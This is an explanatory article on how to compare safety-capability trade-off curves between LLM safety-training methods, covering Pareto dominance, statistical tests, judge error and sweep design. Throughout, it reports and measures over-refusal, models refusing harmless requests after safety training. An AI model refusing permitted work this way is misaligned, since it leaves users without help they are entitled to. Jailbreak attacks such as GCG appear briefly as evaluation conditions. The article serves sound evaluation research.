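# How to compare safety and capability trade-off curves between training methods

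## What a trade-off curve is and when one is better than another

A safety-capability trade-off curve shows how safe and how capable AI models can be when trained with a given method. Each point on the curve is one trained model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use these curves to argue that a new method gives up less capability than an older one for the same level of safety. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In safety training, developers take a model that already writes fluently and train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This usually makes the model somewhat less capable.

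Trade-offs like this are common in engineering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a simple industrial controller, where protecting against worst-case disturbances lowers average performance. The paper describes the corresponding trade-offs in language models as poorly understood.

### Why safety training has a price

One drawback of safety training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes it as a frequent result of training that makes a model safer on harmful prompts.

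Safety training makes models refuse harmless requests partly because of the examples it uses. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, but most of the words in a harmful request are innocent. Someone who wants a fake testimonial video also writes "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate refusal with those phrases as well as with the fraud. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by having another model remove only the harm from the training requests. An "uncensored" version of the open model Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests before safety training. Afterwards it refused 71% of them under a light weighting of the refusal examples, and all of them when it trained on refusals alone. The less the wording of the harmless requests resembled the originals, the fewer the model refused.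 *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in a training answer from the explanation around it, and finds that the statement itself also contributes significantly to false refusals.

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Before safety training, the main model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions and averaged 63.4% on three mathematics and science tests. Training on 1,000 examples with short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8% and the test average to 32.5%. Training instead on a different set of 1,000 examples, with long reasoning before each answer, cut harmful answers to 30.8% and the test average to 56.3%.

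Learning to refuse can make a model worse at mathematics. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the source of the training examples, which usually come from another model and read unlike anything the trained model would write. Training a smaller reasoning model on curt refusals raised its average safety from 38.3% to 99.5% but dropped its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rephrased the same examples in its own words, training left safety at 96.3% and reasoning accuracy at 48.7%. Compared with training on the original examples, rephrasing recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy and lowered safety by about three points.

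Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves some score. *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in the reasoning score from the starting model to the trained one, or zero if the score does not drop. It shows that a small safety step lowers the reasoning score only when the direction that improves safety points partly against the direction that improves reasoning (the inner product of the two gradients is negative). Its method removes the opposing part from each safety step. With this and several other changes to the training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model improved in safety and also slightly in general ability.

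That result is hard to reconcile with *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), whose definition of the safety tax includes the word "inevitably". The size of the tax depends on the method and the data, and in some cases it is close to zero. If the tax were the same for every method, there would be little reason to compare them.

### From a setting to a sweep

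Most safety methods leave one number for the developer to choose, and that number moves the trained model between safety and capability. Xue's team minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

α × (error on harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests, where the right answer is help)

At α = 1, only refusals count. As α falls, helpful answers count for more. In other methods, the developer chooses how much to subtract from the model's reward when an answer is unsafe. The number of safety examples can also control the trade-off. When Xie and colleagues trained on increasingly large samples of the unrevised data, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

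A *setting* is one value of such a number. A *run* is the training of one model at one setting with one random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. A *sweep* is all the runs of one method across its settings, and a *replicate* is a whole sweep trained again with new seeds. Five settings in three replicates take fifteen runs.

Varying a safety setting sometimes produces a regular trade-off curve, but results for language models are often less regular. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) outside language models, changing one safety parameter moved the results along a nearly straight line from high reward to high safety. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tried eight penalties between 5 and 50 on a small language model. Low penalties kept the model helpful but did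 little for safety, and 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, both helpfulness and the share of harmless answers fell. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained a therapy chatbot, found that removing the penalty raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43, but that penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilised training, which left 0.1 as the workable choice. In *DataRx* (2026), a larger share of safety examples from one dataset made models less safe, possibly because the examples were of poor quality.

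A sweep may contain models that nobody would want, however they weigh safety against capability. Removing them requires a rule for when one model is simply worse than another.

### Dominance between two models

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The idea is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth mentioned it earlier (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*). It is useful because you can apply it without deciding how much capability a point of safety is worth.

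Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured two failures in 21 openly available models: how often each refused harmless prompts, and how often it produced unsafe content for toxic ones. Five of the models scored as follows on one benchmark (lower is better in both columns):

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
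| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

On these figures, Qwen and Falcon both dominate Llama. Neither Llama nor DeepSeek dominates the other, because DeepSeek almost never refuses a harmless prompt but answers nearly a third of the toxic ones unsafely. Airavata refuses far more than any other model in the table, yet it still answers more than a tenth of toxic prompts unsafely.

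Across all 21 models, the two failures were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). This doesn't rule out a trade-off, because the models come from different developers and differ in far more than one setting. A trade-off can still appear within a single set of experiments. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the training configurations lay close to a line along which helpfulness fell as safety rose (R² = 0.77), and training for both goals at once only produced another point on that line. A trade-off curve describes one method applied to one starting model and does not apply to language models in general.

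Whether one training method dominates another can depend on the starting model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares LoRA, a way of adapting a model to a task that uses little compute, with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. On two Llama models, SafeLoRA gave more safety but less capability than LoRA, so neither resulting model dominated the other. On a Qwen model adapted to science questions, SafeLoRA lowered both, so the LoRA model dominated.

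The *trade-off curve* of a sweep is the set of its models that no other model in the sweep dominates. In the *BSO* sweep, the models with the largest penalties are dominated, so they are not on the curve. Although it is called a curve, it consists of a few points, and any line drawn between them on a plot represents models that nobody has trained. In multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several competing goals, this set is called an approximation set or Pareto front approximation.

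### Dominance between two curves

Comparing two sets of points is harder than comparing two points, because some models of one method may dominate models of the other while the rest do not. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, worked out the relations that most later work relies on. They had search algorithms in mind and assumed that smaller scores are better. With higher scores better, as is usual for safety and capability, four of their relations read:

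| Curve X compared with curve Y | Condition |
|---|---|
| X weakly dominates Y | For every model of Y, X has a model at least as good on both objectives |
| X is better than Y | X weakly dominates Y, and Y does not weakly dominate X |
| X strictly dominates Y | For every model of Y, X has a model that is higher on both objectives |
| X and Y are incomparable | Neither weakly dominates the other |

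Every curve weakly dominates itself, so without the second half of the definition, every curve would be "better" than itself. Strict dominance implies "better", and "better" implies weak dominance. According to Zitzler and colleagues, most papers in their field use this sense of "better" when they claim superiority, without spelling it out.

Two invented methods show how the relations work. Each has a curve of three models, written as (safety, capability), with higher numbers better:

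- Curve A: (0.60, 0.80), (0.75, 0.70), (0.90, 0.50)
- Curve B: (0.70, 0.75), (0.80, 0.65), (0.85, 0.55)

The curves are incomparable, meaning that neither weakly dominates the other. One unmatched model is enough to rule out weak dominance. A has no match for B's model at (0.80, 0.65), because the only model of A with a safety of at least 0.80 is (0.90, 0.50), and its capability is too low. B has no match for A's model at (0.90, 0.50), because B's safest model reaches only 0.85. None of the six models dominates any other, so pooling them would produce a six-point curve. A has both the most capable model and the safest one, while B is stronger over most of the middle.

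One curve can be better than another because of a single extra model. If (0.90, 0.50) is removed from A, the full curve is better than the shortened one, because it matches both remaining models and has a third that the shortened curve cannot match. A team can therefore get a better curve by training one extra setting, without improving its method. Strict dominance is a more demanding condition. For example, the original A strictly dominates a copy of A with every score lowered by 0.05. Neither relation measures the size of an advantage, and neither can rank A against B. Quality indicators such as hypervolume, the area between a curve and a fixed bad reference point, can do both, but they require an additional judgement about which parts of the curve matter.

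### Three different claims

A claim of a better trade-off can mean any of three things, and papers often support one of them with evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that one model beats another, meaning that its point dominates the other's. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) spells out, for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that the better model must correctly refuse a higher share of harmful requests and correctly answer a higher share of harmless ones. Such a claim may reveal very little about the training methods. Suppose method B's sweep had included a fourth run, at a badly chosen setting, that came out at (0.55, 0.60). A's model at (0.60, 0.80) dominates it, but so does B's own model at (0.70, 0.75), which is why the fourth run would not appear on curve B. A paper that used that run to represent method B could truthfully report a clear win for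 A, although the two curves are incomparable.

A developer who must meet a safety standard needs a different claim, which is that one method is better at the required safety level. Testing this claim means comparing the most capable model that each method produces at or above that level.

| Required safety | Best capability, A | Best capability, B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
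| above 0.60, up to 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| above 0.70, up to 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| above 0.75, up to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| above 0.80, up to 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| above 0.85, up to 0.90 | 0.50 | no model | A |

The lead switches between the two methods four times as the required safety level increases. A team that saw these results before choosing its required level could find support for either method. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish between stating preferences before the optimization and stating them after seeing the trade-offs. A user can legitimately choose a model either way, but a comparison at a given safety level is much stronger evidence that one method is better if the researchers fixed that level in advance.

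The strongest claim is that one method gives a better curve, meaning that its best model is at least as capable as the other method's at every required safety level and more capable at one or more. X weakly dominates Y if, for every model of Y, X has one that is at least as safe and at least as capable. X's curve is then at least as good as Y's at every level, because X can match whichever model Y offers there. Conversely, if X's curve is at least as good at every level, then X weakly dominates Y. For any model of Y, the required level can be set to that model's safety, and X's best model at that level is at least as safe and at least as capable. The claim fails if the other method leads in even one row of the table, and it holds for neither A nor B.

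In the technical report that preceded their article, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002) proposed that nobody should say one algorithm outperforms another unless its outcome is better in this sense. Safety papers often apply a looser standard. In the main figure of *BSO*, Nguyen and colleagues compare five methods, apparently with one model for each, and conclude that theirs shifts the whole frontier outward. One model per method can show that a model dominates its rivals, but not how the rest of the frontiers compare. By contrast, Huang and colleagues tried two safety datasets and found that curt refusals gave the safer model and long reasoning the more capable one. Neither dataset can be called better overall, and only a required safety level could settle the choice.

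### Where chance comes in

The comparison of A and B treats all six pairs of scores as exact, and Zitzler's framework also assumes a single run of each algorithm. Chance affects real scores in four places.

- **Prompts:** a benchmark is a small sample of the requests a model could receive (250 prompts in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, and 313 in StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests), and a different sample would give different scores.
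- **Sampled answers:** chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time.
- **Judge:** another model usually labels the answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges gave stable figures for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful compliance.
- **Training seed:** the same recipe yields a somewhat different model each time, which is why *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots the lowest and highest harmfulness scores among five similarly trained models.

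A new training seed changes the model itself, while the other three sources of variation change only its score. Curves A and B each come from one sweep, and repeating the sweep for either method would move its three points. The attainment function describes this variation by giving the probability that one replicate of the sweep meets a chosen pair of safety and capability targets.

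## Measurement error in a single model's safety and capability scores

Every point on a trade-off curve is an estimate. Testing more prompts reduces the error from a small sample, but not the error from mislabelled answers.

A claim about just two models shows how large both errors can be. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the safety training behind the company's o1 model, which learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules and reasons about them before answering. OpenAI called the result a Pareto improvement: compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. The evidence was a plot with StrongREJECT on one axis and XSTest on the other. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, re-examined the comparison with Claude. They recovered the scores by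 counting pixels in the plot:

| Benchmark | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: harmful prompts handled safely | 274 of 313 (0.875) | 247 of 313 (0.789) |
| XSTest: harmless prompts answered | 232 of 250 (0.928) | 222 of 250 (0.888) |

The StrongREJECT counts are approximate. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) defines the score as a model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) for each prompt. A model can therefore get partial credit on a prompt, which a simple count ignores.

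### The standard error of a rate

If a model handles a share p of n independent prompts correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would achieve on unlimited similar prompts. For o1 on XSTest, it is √(0.928 × 0.072 / 250), or about 0.016. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, which gives 0.896 to 0.960 for o1 and 0.849 to 0.927 for Claude. Because the number of prompts is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

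*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing this number beneath every score. It also notes that the formula overstates the error when prompts can earn partial credit, so the approximation in the StrongREJECT counts probably does too. Capability benchmarks are often much larger than safety benchmarks. For example, a score of 65.5% on MATH, a test of 5,000 mathematics questions, has a standard error of 0.7 points, less than half that of o1's XSTest score.

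The error bars in OpenAI's plot showed one standard deviation, which made them about half as wide as a 95% interval. Bars of the same kind for XSTest, computed from the recovered counts, would run from 0.912 to 0.944 for o1 and from 0.868 to 0.908 for Claude. These bars don't overlap, but the difference between the models is not statistically significant.

The formula fails in two situations common in safety work. The first is a perfect or nearly perfect score. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 313 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 4% chance of the same result. Beyer et al. use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and remains valid for scores at or near 0% or 100%.

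The ordinary standard error can also be too small when prompts come in related groups. If researchers wrap each of 313 harmful requests in twenty jailbreaks, they get 6,260 answers but only 313 independent requests. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44, and a version that treats each passage as a cluster gave 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of a question similarly, by resampling whole questions. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

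### Testing the difference between two models

When two models answer separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On XSTest, o1 leads by 0.040 with a standard error of 0.026. That is 1.55 standard errors, so p is about 0.12. If the two models were equally willing to answer harmless prompts, a gap at least this large would appear in about 12% of samples. Researchers usually require less than 5% to call a difference statistically significant. On StrongREJECT, the lead is 0.086, or 2.9 standard errors, and p is about 0.004.

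Beyer and colleagues conclude that the two public benchmarks alone cannot support a claim of Pareto improvement. They still consider the original findings well supported overall, but only because OpenAI also ran evaluations on larger internal datasets.

The XSTest result depends on very few answers. In the system card, OpenAI gives o1 a score of 0.94, which is 235 of 250, three more than in the plot. Comparing 235 with Claude's 222 would give a p of about 0.04.

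The StrongREJECT result is fragile for a different reason, which is that it depends on labels from an automated judge. The original paper's appendix also reports human labels, on which o1 scored 0.92 and Claude 0.90. Beyer's team repeated the test with those scores and got a p-value of about 0.38. With the human labels, neither benchmark shows a significant difference between the two models.

### Why a claim about both axes needs both tests

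To claim that o1 is better on both axes, Beyer's team required a significant result at the 5% level on each of the two benchmarks. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The claim is false if o1 fails to be better on at least one axis.

Claiming that o1 is better than Claude on both axes requires no correction for multiple testing, because both tests must pass. If o1 were no better on XSTest, for example, a false claim would require a significant XSTest result, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the StrongREJECT requirement can only make it rarer. The p-value for the joint claim is the larger of the two tests' p-values, so it is 0.12 with the automated labels and 0.38 with the human ones. A claim that o1 is better on *at least one* axis does need a correction. Either result would be enough to support it, so the chance of a false claim rises to nearly 10% unless each test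 uses a stricter significance level, such as 2.5%.

Requiring both tests to succeed lowers power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If each test has 80% power and the two use separate prompts, both succeed only 64% of the time. For 80% power overall, each test needs about 89%.

### What "no worse" requires

Dominance is a weaker condition than the one Beyer's team tested, because it allows a tie on one of the two objectives. A tie on XSTest would have been enough for o1. But a non-significant difference is not evidence of a tie, because with only 20 prompts almost any difference would be non-significant. A researcher could appear to show that a new method causes no loss on an objective by testing it on too few prompts.

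A test can show that one model is not worse than another by more than a stated margin, called a non-inferiority margin. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference (its rate minus the other model's) lies above minus the margin. No finite sample can prove that the two rates are exactly equal or that one is not lower by some tiny amount.

For o1 minus Claude on XSTest, the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to +9.1 percentage points, so o1 passes with a margin of two points but fails with a margin of one. On the automated labels, the public data therefore support the claim that o1 is safer on StrongREJECT and at most two points worse on XSTest, which is weaker than OpenAI's claim. On the human labels, o1 has no significant advantage on either axis, so the data don't support the weaker claim at any margin.

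The verdict can depend on the margin, so researchers have to choose it before they see the scores and base it on what matters to users, such as how many extra refusals per hundred harmless requests would be a problem. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier paper for treating accuracy losses of up to 2% as negligible, a threshold they call arbitrary. In one of their own tests, compressing part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's computation lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss too consistent to be chance (p about 0.00002). The p-value doesn't measure whether a loss of that size matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan that fixed its equivalence bounds in advance.

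A claim that uses a non-inferiority margin must still pass two tests, one showing superiority on either safety or capability and one showing non-inferiority on the other. Researchers should state in advance which of the two they expect to improve. Otherwise they have two chances to find an improvement and must correct for multiple comparisons.

### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

Both o1 and Claude answered the same 250 XSTest questions, and some questions are harder than others for every model. The tests so far treat the two models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test removes the shared difficulty from the comparison.

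McNemar's test, from 1947, is the standard paired test for answers scored as right or wrong. It uses two counts, the number of prompts that only the first model gets right (b) and the number that only the second gets right (c). It ignores prompts that both models get right or both get wrong, because these don't affect the difference between their scores. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. Kübler and colleagues compute the p-value exactly from that distribution. McNemar's original version compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution, which works well when there are many disagreements.

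The published XSTest totals do not reveal b and c. They show that o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28, but not how many of those prompts were the same. The difference is always ten, while the p-value varies widely:

| Refused by both | Refused only by Claude | Refused only by o1 | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 13 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
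| 18 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

The difference would be significant if Claude had also refused at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 refused, but only about two refusals would coincide if the two models' errors were unrelated. The StrongREJECT gap on the automated labels would be significant with any overlap, since p is only about 0.01 even with no shared errors.

A rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, narrows the range for XSTest. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p), which is half what an unpaired test assumes. For XSTest, this implies about 21 disagreements, and so 12 or 13 shared refusals, which puts the p-value almost exactly at 0.05. The rule comes from benchmarks such as coding and mathematics tests, and over-refusal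 may behave differently, so the public totals aren't enough to tell whether the difference is statistically significant.

Pairing helps more when the models are more alike. Kübler's team compares models with compressed versions of themselves, where typically about 10% of answers change between right and wrong and accuracy is around 50%. An unpaired test would then overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Two models trained from the same starting model with different safety methods are probably less alike than a model and its compressed version, but more alike than two models from rival companies.

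Paired tests only require evaluators to keep each model's individual answers. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page has prompt-level results for 81 models on all 450 XSTest prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones, so anyone can run paired tests on those models. Some researchers who train models for several goals at once already use paired tests. For example, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) applies McNemar's test to every pair of models it compares.

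### How many prompts a comparison needs

A researcher can work out the necessary number of prompts before running anything. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models on one prompt. To detect 0.93 against 0.89 with unpaired scores, V is 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.163, and n comes to about 800 prompts per model. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. With that many, the power is about 35%, so roughly two studies in three would miss a real difference of this size.

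| Comparison (80% power) | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 0.93 against 0.89, paired, using Wang's rule | 400 |
| 0.93 against 0.89, unpaired | 800 |
| 0.92 against 0.90, unpaired | 3,200 |
| Two equal models at 0.90, showing one is at most 2 points worse, unpaired | 3,500 |

Miller arrives at a similar sample size in a different example, which involves a three-point difference between models with moderately correlated scores, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. If the claim covers both safety and capability and each test needs 89% power, the required number of prompts rises from 800 to about 1,050.

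Measuring over-refusal on more prompts takes little extra compute, because each prompt needs only one answer. Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or using the 1,306 harmless prompts of CoCoNot, a larger dataset of the same kind. Harmful prompts take much more compute when researchers use them to attack the model. GCG, a widely used attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, runs the model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that requiring larger datasets would shut out some academic groups, and that a small dataset can be enough if the effect is large.

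*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a reasoning model with two versions of it that had further safety training, called SafePATH and STAR-1. On XSTest, the original refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, SafePATH 41.2% and STAR-1 36.4%. Both increases are about 10 standard errors or more, so 250 prompts are enough to show that both methods cause over-refusal. They are too few to rank the two methods, since an unpaired test of 41.2% against 36.4% gives a p-value of about 0.27. On harmless-looking fragments that the model had to piece together into a harmful request, SafePATH was clearly safer, with 18% unsafe answers against 45% for STAR-1. SafePATH therefore dominates STAR-1 unless STAR-1 really refuses fewer harmless prompts, in which case neither dominates, and the data are insufficient to tell which is true.

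Another way to reduce the error is to sample several answers to each prompt and average the scores. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. Wang finds that in paired comparisons the noise from sampling answers is usually larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the scores of models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

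Some researchers instead make the model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word. Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. Changing it can shift the average score, and in one of his examples it triples the variance from the choice of questions. The shift can make a safety score misleading, since a model that looks safe when deterministic may still produce harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling. None of these techniques addresses the variation between training seeds. Addressing that requires training more models.

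### Judges that err differently for different models

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers, and it flags some harmless ones. Let h be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, f the share of acceptable answers it flags by mistake, and a the model's true rate of harmful answers. The measured rate is then, on average,

h × a + f × (1 − a)

If h and f were the same for every model, the judge would shrink the differences between models but preserve their order. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they differ. Two models both give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge must therefore flag 76% of harmful and 16% of acceptable answers from one model, but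 90% and 30% from the other. With 313 prompts per model, a gap of that size has a p-value below 0.001, although the models are equally safe. A larger benchmark would make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

Something similar seems to have happened with o1. The judge's safety scores were lower than the human labels by 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 points for o1. The difference between those errors accounts for about three quarters of the 8.6-point gap on StrongREJECT.

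The amount by which judges disagree can differ even between models trained from the same starting point. Beyer and colleagues ran 10 attacks on 25 models and had two widely used judges label all 5.3 million answers. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models, and it differed considerably among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Training changes how a model writes as well as what it will help with. If one method teaches curt refusals and another teaches long explanations, at least one of them may produce answers unlike those the judge was built to label.

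The usual precaution is to check a sample by hand. Beyer's team suggests about 100 answers for each new method, and Chouldechova's team asks researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model. Once h and f are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

A hundred answers will reveal a large bias but are rarely enough for this correction. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, a random sample of a hundred will contain about ten harmful ones, and an estimate of h based on ten answers has a standard error of about 0.13. When comparing safe models, it makes more sense to have people label many of the answers on which the models disagree, without knowing which model wrote them. Human labellers make mistakes too, but this way they can't favour a model by name.

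### Whether the scores measure safety

Even precise scores from an unbiased judge can't be compared if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation was credited with a success if the best of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while GCG got one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova's team repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, another Llama 2 model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Two safety methods are comparable only if both models are tested with the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

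Technical choices that seem minor also affect scores. Beyer's team ran the GCG attack against one Llama 3.1 model in several reasonable configurations, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the chat template (the hidden formatting around a user's message). Leaving out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) lowered the rate to 47%. If a researcher copies another method's safety score from a different paper, the difference in scores may therefore come from the templates rather than the methods. A score also overstates a model's performance when the method's training data resembles the test, because the model has learned the benchmark's style of request and may do worse on others.

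Safety scores have a more basic problem when benchmarks label acceptable prompts as harmful. Chouldechova's team inspected 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study and found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the developers' policies, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Most such benchmarks equate safety with refusal, so a model loses safety points for answering the acceptable prompts. In a trade-off comparison, this raises the safety score of a method that teaches models to refuse anything on a sensitive topic, and makes a method that teaches finer distinctions look less safe than it is.

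## Building a curve from training runs

Researchers choose how many settings to include in a sweep, how far apart those settings are, how long each run lasts and how much tuning to do beforehand. If they make these choices differently for two methods, one curve can look better even when the methods are equally good.

### One model per run or a whole curve per run

The tools for comparing trade-off curves come mainly from evolutionary optimization, where one run produces a whole curve. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation it scores them on every objective, keeps those that few others dominate, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the survivors. The final population lies along the trade-off curve, and another run with a new seed produces another curve.

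Safety training usually produces one model per run, so researchers must build a curve from several runs. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for PLC, a method that trains a language model for several goals at once. In six runs, they gave one goal a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 and the other goal the remainder. Repeating the sweep would take six more runs.

Some methods need much less training to produce a curve. Rewarded soups, which Tan's team compared with PLC, trains one model per goal and then averages the models' parameters in different proportions. With two goals, two training runs are enough to produce any number of intermediate models. Reward in Context (RiC), another method in the comparison, puts the desired rewards into the prompt, so changing the prompt gives a different point on the curve. Adding a point then requires only another evaluation.

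However, points from the same training run are not independent, because an unlucky seed can shift them all together. Twenty points from one RiC model therefore count as one replicate. The size of the shift depends on the training algorithm. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) adjusts a model by adding trained changes to its parameters, and compares the changes from three seeds by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.998 with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, but fell to 0.257 for the overall helpfulness change with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

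Comparing a method that returns a curve with one that returns a point can be misleading. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied an evolutionary algorithm to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a language model. In 48 GPU-hours, a run returned 187 different models on average, while DPO returned one in the same time. On the plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, EvoPref's models extend across the whole trade-off, while those from DPO and similar methods cluster in a narrow region. But DPO ran at a single setting, and repeating one setting with new seeds would produce a cluster even if the method could cover a wide range. The experiment doesn't show how EvoPref would compare with a sweep of DPO settings on the same budget, such as five runs of 9.6 GPU-hours each.

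### Equal numbers of models

A larger sweep has an advantage because a single extra model can improve a curve. When Guo's team raised EvoPref's population from 8 to 32 and then 64, the hypervolume (the space a curve covers) rose from 0.804 to 0.849 and then 0.860. Part of that gain may come from a more thorough search rather than from the number of models.

Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) separate these two effects in *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*. They ran four evolutionary algorithms on a standard test problem with five objectives, using populations of 210, 1,001 and 5,985 solutions, and averaged the hypervolume of the final population over 31 runs. Each run could evaluate 210,000 solutions, so a population of 210 could evolve for 1,000 generations, but one of 5,985 for only about 35. The highest average overall came from MOEA/D-Tch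 with 5,985 solutions, although that algorithm did poorly with 210. This was not yet evidence that MOEA/D-Tch was best, because some of the other algorithms' results were based on far fewer solutions.

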